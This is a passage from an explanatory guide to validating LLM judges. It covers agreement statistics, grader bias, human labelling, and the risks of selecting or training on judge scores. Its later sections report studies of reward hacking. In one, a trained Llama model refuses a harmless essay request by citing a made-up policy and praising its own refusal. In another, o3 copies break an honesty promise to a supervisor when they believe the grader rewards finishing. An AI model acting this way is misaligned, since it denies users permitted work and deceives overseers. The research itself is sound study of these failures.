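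A judge with a low detection rate may still have registered the damage internally. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, examined Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as they scored summaries. The researchers trained simple statistical models to predict experts' ratings from a few dozen features of the judges' internal activity. These predictions usually agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did. The method requires expert ratings and access to the model's internal values, so someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it.

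### Controls that are too easy or wrong

A judge that rejects shuffled words can still give Output C undeserved credit, because shuffled words are obviously broken, while Output C is grammatical, contains imagery and seems purposeful. Zhu's first set of test answers was so easy that the judges' scores matched the correct ones almost perfectly, which left no errors to study. The false-credit rate became visible only after Zhu made the set harder.

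A harder control for the lighthouse passage could keep ordinary sentences but put the source's words in the wrong places:

> "The keeper was repaired in 2003. Its last clock, Ines Vale, automated the village until dawn."

This text conveys none of the four key facts, but it looks far more like a summary than a list of words does. The evaluator can then add more poetic versions, and real outputs that several people have read and found empty. The false-credit rate for each group is more useful than the overall average, because many easy controls can make a weak judge look safe.

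An edit can also fail to do the intended damage, in which case a judge that gives the same score may be right. Swapping the two sentences of Output B puts the storm before the automation, and the result still reads well. Cutting the end off a rambling answer may even improve it. One of KC's edits removes capitalised and other name-like words, but Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters, so a rule that relies on capitals would find no names in them.

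*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) distinguishes the bias of a judge from the soundness of the texts used to test it. This matters most when a language model writes those texts. Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o edit 16 records of AI agents at work so that each would break the rubric, and a human reviewer had to correct 14 of them. Hassell and colleagues check the edits with a separate model, which they note can also make mistakes.

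Artificial damage can still be a useful substitute for human ratings. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) compared automatic measures of quality using texts that a model had made worse by controlled amounts. On question answering, the results correlated at more than 0.9 with those from human ratings. The correlations were lower for Hausa, Zulu and Xhosa, perhaps because the model that damaged the texts was less proficient in those languages.

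## Measuring consistency and agreement with human graders

A judge can pass every control test and still grade ordinary outputs badly, because evaluators build controls only for failures they have thought of. To find out how well it grades ordinary outputs, they have to compare its scores with those of human graders. That comparison means little if the judge's scores for the same output change from run to run, so it makes sense to check the judge's consistency first.

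### Repeating the same prompt

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three open models the same prompts three times with the same settings. One task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its article, and another was to choose between two chatbots' answers. The researchers measured each model's agreement with itself on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and 0.8 is the usual minimum for good agreement. The last three columns give the balanced accuracy of the summary verdicts against human labels.

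| Judge | Self-agreement, summaries | Self-agreement, chatbots | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3, the steadiest of the three, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61% of the chatbot comparisons.

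Sampling is the random choice among likely words that makes a model's answers vary. With sampling off, the judge gives the same verdict every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off hurts accuracy, but the drop is at most 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the usual variation between runs. A better reason to leave sampling on is that repeated runs show which verdicts are close. Without sampling, a verdict the judge would give 51% of the time looks as firm as one it would give 99% of the time.

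Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by one to three points. It can't do much more, because it only makes the judge's more frequent verdict even more frequent. Suppose a judge wrongly credits Output C, the nonsense about salt gears, with clock repairs. If it does this in 40% of single runs, the majority of three will be wrong 35% of the time. If it does this in 70% of runs, the majority will be wrong 78% of the time.

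### Which single verdicts to trust

An evaluator with a few hours of human help would like to know which verdicts most need checking. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate this for panels of judges that vote on two options, without using any human labels. They fit a statistical model that separates three influences on each vote: the panel's shared preference on that item, the judge's own habits, and the conditions, such as the order of the answers or the strictness of the rubric. They then look for three warning signs:

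- The panel's shared preference is close to even.
- A judge's confidence doesn't match what the other judges' votes predict.
- The preference shifts when the conditions change.

Each sign becomes a percentile z between 0 and 1, relative to other items, and the three combine into a risk score:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁) × (1 − z₂) × (1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

Percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 give a risk score of 0.79. Across five collections of verdicts, the panels' majority votes were wrong 27% of the time on average. In the half of votes with the lowest risk scores, 14.7% were wrong, compared with 17.4% when the researchers picked the half using a simpler measure of the panel's uncertainty.

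The method is most useful when nearly all the judges agree, because a vote count then gives no sign that they may be wrong. In one comparison, the whole panel's choice contradicted the human label. The method still gave the item a risk score of 0.97, because the judges' preference was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. But a 14.7% error rate is too high to accept verdicts without review. Two of the five collections also had only 83 and 40 test items, and the experiments don't cover rubric totals.

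### One hundred verdicts

Now suppose a person and a judge each decide whether an output meets a criterion, 100 times:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: met** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Human: not met** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 verdicts. That sounds good until one notices that a judge that rejected everything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept their own share of "met" verdicts but handed them out at random:

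chance agreement = 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65

kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

An evaluator can't tell from 85% agreement or a kappa of 0.57 which way the judge errs. The judge wrongly credits 10 of the 80 unmet criteria, a false-credit rate of 12.5%, so 10 of the 25 points it awards are undeserved. It also misses 5 of the 20 criteria that are met. If it had instead wrongly credited 5 criteria and missed 10, with its correct scores unchanged, agreement and kappa would be the same, but the false-credit rate would be 5 in 75, or 6.7%.

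Kappa also depends on how many criteria the outputs meet. Here is the same judge, with the same two error rates, on different sets of outputs:

| Share of criteria met | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 0.63 |
| 20% | 85% | 0.57 |
| 5% | 87% | 0.31 |

Agreement rises and kappa falls, even though the judge hasn't changed. For yes-or-no criteria, the table of four counts is the most useful thing an evaluator can publish, because readers can calculate agreement, kappa and similar measures from it.

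### Scores on a scale

With scores from 1 to 5, plain kappa treats a miss by one point as harshly as a miss by four. Weighted kappa counts larger misses more, usually by squaring them:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

This measure can look good even when the judge rarely matches the human grader's exact score, because a judge that separates terrible texts from excellent ones avoids all the heavily penalized errors.

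Krippendorff's alpha, which Haldar and Hockenmaier used to measure self-agreement, has the same form. It works with any number of graders and with missing scores, and it estimates chance disagreement from all graders' pooled scores. Rank correlation compares only how graders order the texts.

These statistics can give very different results for the same judge. Suppose a person gives five summaries 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, although the two never give the same score. With squared differences, weighted kappa is 0.24 and alpha is −0.10, which is worse than chance. The judge works well for ranking these summaries, but if the pass mark is 4, it will wrongly fail one of the five.

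*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* compared the scores of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with those of experts on 1,600 news summaries. For coherence, alpha was 0.52 for Gemma 3 and 0.56 for Qwen 3.5, but for fluency it was −0.38 and −0.19. The models may just have been stricter than the experts, who found nearly all the summaries fluent. A stricter judge could get a negative alpha without reversing the experts' ranking. Comparing average scores and checking the rank correlation would show whether that happened here.

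Agreement between human graders is the natural standard for judging a model's agreement with them. On the same collection of summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier report agreement among the experts of 0.80 for consistency with the source but only 0.40 for relevance. Gemma and Qwen reached 0.47 and 0.51 for relevance, but this doesn't make them better than the experts, because their scores were compared with the median of three experts, which is less noisy than one person's opinion. As with ratings of creativity, low agreement can come from differences among the human graders as much as from the model's errors.

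### How accurate single verdicts are

A judge's totals can match human graders' totals even when its verdicts on single criteria are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. RubricEval, a test by Pan and colleagues, checks those verdicts, but its results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the cases. Four judges first marked whole lists of criteria for real model responses, and the researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then marked the remaining criteria one at a time. The 2,034 cases on which they were now unanimous became the easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts, and the 1,452 cases on which both models agreed became the hard set.

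On the easy set, balanced accuracy ranged from 64% for Llama 3.1 8B to 90% for Qwen3-235B. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 56% and Gemini 3 Pro 83%. The top score, o3's 85%, is hard to trust because o3 had helped to set the labels. People who checked 160 labels agreed with 85% of them, so even a judge that always agreed with those people would have scored only about 85% on that sample.

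Accuracy on an ordinary rubric should be higher, because the selection removed the criteria that every judge found easy. It also removed any mistakes that all four judges shared.

Pan and colleagues found that giving each criterion its own request raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 70% to 82%, a much clearer benefit than the RAND study found with biology answers. But two of their choices favoured separate requests. They kept only criteria that caused disagreement when judges marked whole lists, and they took the easy labels from verdicts given one at a time.

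In the 506 human-labelled cases, the four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they agreed, but the majority was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. Disagreement is therefore a simple sign that a person should check the case.

### Finding the poor summaries

Evaluators usually care most about bad outputs, which may be too rare to affect overall agreement much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines how well judges find them. It uses news summaries that developers of summarisation systems had rated from 1 to 5, and counts a summary as poor on a given quality if its rating was 3 or lower. The table shows GPT-4's results.

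| Quality | Summaries that were poor | GPT-4's "poor" verdicts that were right | Poor summaries that GPT-4 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 79% | 48% |
| Consistency with the source | 10% | 65% | 71% |
| Fluency | 7% | 52% | 43% |
| Relevance | 21% | 44% | 69% |

GPT-4 judged consistency correctly for roughly 94% of all summaries, but it missed 29% of the inconsistent ones. When judging coherence, it missed more than half of the poor summaries.

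Some disagreements arose because the developers had accepted summaries with spelling mistakes, which the models correctly flagged. In other cases the models lowered a summary's coherence score because of a factual error, which was a separate criterion. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models should be better judges.

Li and colleagues found that combining judges helped much less than it would if the judges' errors were independent. If three judges each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs only 10.4% of the time. The study used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged summaries that are actually poor with the share of poor summaries that the judge flags. Averaging the ratings of three strong models (GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet) raised F1 for poor summaries by 0.02 to 0.03 over the best of the three. With three weaker models, the change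 ranged from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.01.

Shared errors are a likely reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 verdicts on which a cheaper specialised model was confident but wrong according to the labels. The median verdict of three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer on 82 to 84 of them, depending on the setting. On all seven collections with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, which would make the judges look worse than they are. Either way, a second and third judge can't replace a person, because they may read "unpaid clocks" as clock repair for the same reason the first did.

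### When more than one verdict is defensible

The statistics so far assume that each criterion has one right verdict. But graders might disagree about whether the earlier retelling, in which "the light no longer needed Ines Vale" until the power failed and "hers was the only light until dawn", conveys K5, that her skill still mattered after automation. Of ten graders, four might think only "met" is reasonable, three might think only "not met" is, and three might be able to defend either.

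If the three undecided graders have to choose, the vote is 7 to 3 for "met" if they all pick "met", and 6 to 4 for "not met" if they all pick "not met". The majority verdict can therefore reverse without anyone changing their mind about the text. A judge that makes the opposite choice from these three will look inaccurate, even if its interpretation of the retelling matches theirs.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, recommend asking graders to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. In the example, seven graders accept "met" and six accept "not met", and these counts don't depend on how anyone breaks a tie. The judge answers in the same way, and the evaluator compares how often people and the judge accept each option. They also prove that forced choices alone can't recover this information unless the task tells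 graders how to resolve doubt, for instance by adding a "maybe" option for cases where both answers are reasonable.

Using forced choice instead of fuller ratings can change which judge an evaluator picks. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judge that looked best under forced choice performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with the fuller ratings. In an example with eight models and a task about toxic comments, from an earlier version of the paper by Guerdan and colleagues, Mistral Small was the best judge by the fuller ratings but second to last under forced choice.

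The 31% is the worst case, with the fuller ratings treated as the correct standard. That standard seems right for K5. For K1 to K4, which cover the facts about the lighthouse, a clearer rule would usually be better than allowing more answers. If graders accept both verdicts on most criteria, almost any judge will agree with them, so the evaluator should also report how often graders accept both.

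How to treat doubtful cases depends on the purpose. A moderator may want to remove a comment if at least one reasonable reading of it is toxic. Someone who wants to avoid false credit could withhold the point unless "met" is the only reasonable verdict.

### Correcting the judge's average

Once people have labelled enough verdicts, an evaluator can correct a judge's average even though the judge still makes mistakes. Suppose a judge passes 55% of a system's outputs on some criterion. Human labels show that it credits 90% of the outputs that meet the criterion (the true-credit rate) and 20% of those that don't (the false-credit rate). The observed pass rate mixes the two:

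observed rate = true rate × 0.9 + (1 − true rate) × 0.2

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (0.55 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula assumes that the human labels are right and that the two rates apply to the outputs being scored, but the rates may differ for another system. If a second system writes ornate nonsense that raises the false-credit rate to 0.35, the same 55% pass rate means a true rate of 0.36. An evaluator who compares two systems therefore needs labels for both.

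The correction also makes the estimate less certain. Suppose the 55% comes from 1,000 outputs, and the two rates come from 100 outputs that meet the criterion and 100 that don't. If we ignore the judge's errors, the 95% range for the pass rate is about 0.52 to 0.58, which excludes the corrected estimate. After the correction, the range is about 0.42 to 0.58. Most of this width comes from having only 200 human labels, so running the judge on another 10,000 outputs would hardly narrow it. The closer the two rates are, the wider the range, and if they are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

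A simpler method works for scores on a scale. If the judge's average over all outputs is 3.8, and people score a random sample of them on average 0.5 points lower than the judge does, the corrected average is 3.3. Neither correction changes individual verdicts, so Output C keeps the points the judge gave it.

### A regression model of grader bias

A judge that is equally generous to everyone leaves the ranking of systems alone. The trouble starts when it is more generous to some systems than to others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a regression model in 2025 that can tell these cases apart. A regression estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. A simple version for two systems would be:

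score = baseline + grader effect + system effect + (grader × system) effect + noise

Here is an invented example:

| | System P | System Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Judge average | 3.5 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

The judge scores P half a point higher than people do, which is ordinary leniency, but it scores Q a full point higher. The extra half point is the grader × system effect, and it more than doubles Q's apparent lead over P. An evaluator can add a term for length to the analysis to check whether the judge favours Q simply because its outputs are longer.

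The institute's version is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single number. It handles both scores and pairwise preferences, and it estimates the judge's bias and the systems' quality together. But it can only detect biases that somebody has included as a term in the model. A grader × length effect also shows only that people and the judge treat length differently, and the people may be the ones who are wrong.

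*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) treats human graders as fallible too. It estimates how severely each of 17 language models and eight people grades, and separately estimates the quality of the summaries. The disagreement that these estimates don't explain helps to identify the summaries that are hard to judge.

### Choosing what people should label

All of these estimates depend on which outputs people label. A random sample may contain hardly any of the failures that matter. If one output in a hundred is nonsense like Output C, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

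The evaluator can instead divide the outputs into groups and draw a random sample from each. Useful groups for summaries and retellings include:

- outputs with no checkable claims
- outputs with high marks for style and few key facts
- outputs on which judges, or repeated runs of one judge, disagree
- outputs that are unusually short, long or odd in their vocabulary
- everything else

Every group should include outputs that the judge scored highly, because someone who reviews only the low scores will find scores that are too low but never credit that an output didn't earn.

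The evaluator then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs look strange and people label 100 of these and 100 of the others. The judge turns out to have wrongly passed 40 of the strange ones and 2 of the ordinary ones. The raw figure, 42 in 200, is 21%, but the weighted estimate is:

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 2% = 2.8%

Most of that 2.8% comes from the ordinary outputs, where the observed rate of 2 in 100 is consistent with true rates from about 0.2% to 7%. An evaluator who mainly wants an accurate average should therefore label mostly ordinary outputs. Labeling strange outputs is more useful for learning how the judge fails.

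Sampling only the cases where judges disagree would miss the errors they share, which are common. Pan and colleagues sampled their human-labelled cases this way and balanced them between "met" and "not met", which suited their test of ways to settle disputes. The accuracies they report don't apply to everyday grading, and error rates from such a sample are unsuitable for the correction formula. Control texts are worth adding to check the graders, but they should be excluded from the weighted average.

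People should grade without seeing the judge's verdict, and those who check coverage should work without the source, as the judge does and for the same reason. At least two people should grade part of the sample independently. Haldar and Hockenmaier also recommend measuring how consistent people are with themselves, which an evaluator can do by having them regrade some of the texts a few weeks later. If the evaluator uses the labels to improve the judge's prompt, the final estimate should use labels on new texts, because the new prompt may work better on the original texts than on others.

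## When outputs are selected or trained on the judge's score

A judge that occasionally gives full marks to nonsense does little harm if the evaluator only wants a system's average score. If 2% of the drafts are texts like Output C, and each gets 10 out of 10 instead of 0, the average rises by only 0.2 points. The same judge does much more harm when someone uses its scores to pick the best of many drafts, because the highest-scoring draft is often one that the judge has overrated.

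If no good draft scores above 9, a false 10 wins whenever a batch contains one. For a batch of 50, the chance of this is:

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

If 2% of drafts are worthless but score a 10, and no other draft does, the chance that a worthless draft wins is 18% with 10 drafts and 98% with 200. Writing more drafts, which should produce a better winner, therefore makes a worthless one more likely. Good drafts that earn a 10 reduce the risk but don't remove it. If another 2% of drafts deserve a 10 and get it, and the evaluator picks at random among ties, a worthless draft still wins in 44% of batches of 50.

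Some kinds of judge error do less harm than others when drafts are selected by score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a simulation in which each draft's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the draft with the highest score wins. When the errors followed a bell curve, the winner's true quality kept rising as the number of drafts grew to 65,536. When most errors were small but a few were enormous, the winner was hardly better than an average draft, however many drafts there were. A rubric score has a maximum, which limits the size of its errors, but a judge that is nearly always right but sometimes gives full marks to nonsense has a similar weakness.

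### Why errors at the top matter most

Training a model on a judge's score repeats this selection thousands of times, each time making the model more likely to write the kind of answer that scored best. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give the standard formula for where such training leads:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and β sets how closely the model must keep to its original behaviour, with smaller values allowing larger changes. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, nonsense makes up 2% of the drafts and always scores 1, and everything else scores 0.7. Nonsense then grows to 29% of what the model writes when β is 0.1, and to 89% when β is 0.05.

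High scores have far more influence than middling ones in this formula. With β at 0.1, a score of 1 raises an answer's probability 148 times as much as a score of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation, in which scores keep rising while quality falls, comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. In their calculations, a judge that misranked only the best answers seemed acceptable after light training, but quality collapsed with heavier training. A judge that ranked the top 10% correctly and misranked the rest soon did almost as well as a perfect one.

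That last result depends on bad answers staying out of the top 10%. If the judge wrongly gives output C a 10, a worthless text is among the answers with the most influence. A judge that occasionally confuses a 0 with a 10 is therefore not good enough for training, though one that confuses a 3 with a 4 probably is.

### Training on one judge and checking with another

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested training on a judge's scores for requests that have no checkable answer. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality, and trained smaller judges on about 164,000 answers it had scored from 0 to 9. Some of these judges returned a score directly, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three small chat models on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps,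 and gpt-oss-120b scored the chat models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

The table shows four of the judges, with agreement on the usual scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Final scores from this judge | Final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.88 | high | low |
| No reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 0.90 | high | low |
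| Reasoning, learned from scores alone | 0.86 | high | low |
| Reasoning, learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning | 0.89 | high | high |

All four judges agreed well with the standard before training, but training on the scores of three of them produced bad models. Agreement on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be when a model is trained on its scores. A larger judge without reasoning only delayed the decline.

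The apparent success in the last row is misleading, because a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse requests. It would cite a made-up policy that forbade the task, then add an assessment praising its own refusal. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused, and gpt-oss-120b gave the refusal 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. The judge's prompt already contained rules against manipulation, and rewriting it to target this trick didn't help.

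The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a widely used test, GPT-4.1 rated the small Llama model's answers above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That put the Llama model ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. But it scored only 39% on the section with harder requests, and the other two chat models didn't do as well on the test. Newer judges may also detect the trick.

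gpt-oss-120b probably missed the exploit because the small judge was trained on its reasoning. A judge trained on another model's reasoning may also pick up that model's weaknesses, so a chat model that learns to exploit the judge can also exploit the other model. When the small judge wasn't trained on that reasoning, the chat models got high scores only from the small judge.

A refusal to retell the lighthouse passage would convey none of K1 to K4. It should therefore get no credit on a separate check for coverage of what work the last keeper did, but the experiment didn't include such a check.

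### Models that follow the grader

The Llama model may have had no notion of a judge, since training can reinforce any wording that happens to score well. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that training can also make a model act on what it believes its grader will reward, where a grader is any automatic process that scores the model's outputs.

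The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version further on invented documents. In the documents used for some copies, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the documents used for the others, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave every copy a coding task in which it could either keep a promise of honesty to its supervisor or break it to finish the work. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

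| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

One belief would prove little without the opposing one. As OpenAI explains on its alignment blog, a model told only that its grader likes a certain coding style might adopt that style because it assumes users like it too.

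The tendency to side with the grader also grew on average across 14 coding tests, though by varying amounts. When the documents involved a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders, without a grader, the later versions differed much less from the earlier ones. The released o3 also had safety training, so it may behave differently.

If a model with this tendency had learned that judges reward literary imagery, it could use such imagery straight away, without having to discover by chance that ornate nonsense scores well.

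### Where GPT-5's ornate prose came from

Christoph Heilig found GPT-5's fiction ornate and often incoherent. In August 2025 he proposed that training on other models' approval had taught GPT-5 to write text that language models rate highly, even where people can't make sense of it.

The hypothesis fits The Star's report that GPT models praised his pseudo-literary nonsense. It also fits the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which a model trained on one judge's scores learned to write text that stronger judges overrated. OpenAI has used scores of GPT-5's responses as a reward in training, but for sycophancy rather than literary quality, according to a company statement quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong post about the model's release.

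A later case shows that a faulty reward can spread a stylistic habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins for no good reason. The company traced this to a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes during training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and that mentions increased again in that model even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

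This makes Heilig's explanation plausible, but it isn't evidence about GPT-5's prose in August 2025. Models from one company could also share a taste because they learned from similar texts. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to release its training data, including a record of who or what scored GPT-5's creative writing, and samples from before and after the training that used those scores.

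Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, offer a rival account in which the approval comes from people. They define kitsch as work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal, with stock emotions and a competent, conventional style. They argue that models produce it because learning to predict the next word favours common phrases and feelings, and further training on human preferences favours whatever pleases most people.

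To test whether readers notice, the researchers had GPT-4o write new stories from the premises of ten prize-winning stories of about 500 words. In the main study, 101 people compared the pairs without knowing which story was GPT-4o's. They judged GPT-4o's story kitschier 59.5% of the time, but this depended heavily on how they defined kitsch. The figure was 85.1% among people who took it to mean emotionally charged content and 31.8% among those who took it to mean bad art. Readers enjoyed GPT-4o's story more in 67% of the comparisons.

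The two accounts predict different prose. Training on human approval should produce stories that are easy to follow and pleasant to read, like GPT-4o's. Heilig's account better explains stories that people find incoherent. Neither has been tested directly, because Klinge and colleagues used only one finished model and didn't compare its stories before and after training on preferences. Both could be true. A developer might train a judge to imitate human approval, and a model might then exploit that judge's mistakes until its prose no longer pleased people.

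### Held-back judges, revised rubrics and human readers

An evaluator can use a second judge only to check the results, keeping it out of selection and training. If this judge accepts a fifth of the false winners, independently of the first judge's errors, the share of 50-draft batches that yield an accepted false winner falls from 64% to 13%. If it makes all the same errors as the first judge, the figure stays at 64%.

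In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, low scores from gpt-oss-120b exposed the problem with three of the judges in the table, but its high scores hid the problem with the fourth. A falling score from a held-back judge is therefore a good reason to stop training, while a rising one is only weak evidence that the outputs are improving. Since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, a judge from another company might have caught the refusals. The evaluator also has to avoid using the held-back judge to choose between versions of a model, because its scores then become part of the selection.

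Another remedy is to revise the rubric so that it separates the best outputs. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, compare the two highest-scoring answers from a pool, and add criteria that told them apart. For one medical question, two good answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Repeating this with strong and varied answers before training gave better results than using the first rubrics:

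| Measure | First rubrics | Revised rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers: wins against a stronger model | 21.7% | 34.4% |
| Finance answers: wins against a stronger model | 37.2% | 49.6% |
| HealthBench score | 0.30 | 0.35 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the first two rows may partly reflect its own preferences. HealthBench uses physicians' criteria, so it is better evidence of a real improvement. The revised rubrics delayed over-optimisation but didn't prevent it. On pairs of good answers, they agreed with GPT-4.1's preference at most 49.2% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

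In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes new criteria for each pair of outputs during training. It lists the differences between the two outputs, turns them into weighted criteria, and compares the outputs on each criterion using a scale from −2 to 2. Ordinary code combines the results, and separate programs check requirements such as length and format. The researchers report steady gains over a reward model that returns a single score, but this comparison can't show how much the new criteria contributed.

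These criteria share the weakness of any rubric written after reading the outputs. A judge that compares Output C with the plain Output B might add a criterion for poetic imagery. For retellings, it seems safer to keep K1 to K4 as fixed requirements and change only the criteria for literary quality.

People should also read the highest-scoring outputs, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the refusals. In the earlier example, 2% of drafts were nonsense with a false 10 and another 2% deserved their 10. Someone who read five random drafts would have a 10% chance of finding any nonsense, but reading five of the drafts that scored 10 would raise the chance to 97%.

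People should read the outputs later in training as well as at the start. In the runs where gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising, they rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the models had found a strategy that worked. A good time to read the outputs again is when scores suddenly start rising faster. Readers should check whether the text did what the user asked and whether they can tell what happened in it. Asking only whether they enjoyed it would favour the kind of story that Klinge and colleagues call kitsch.
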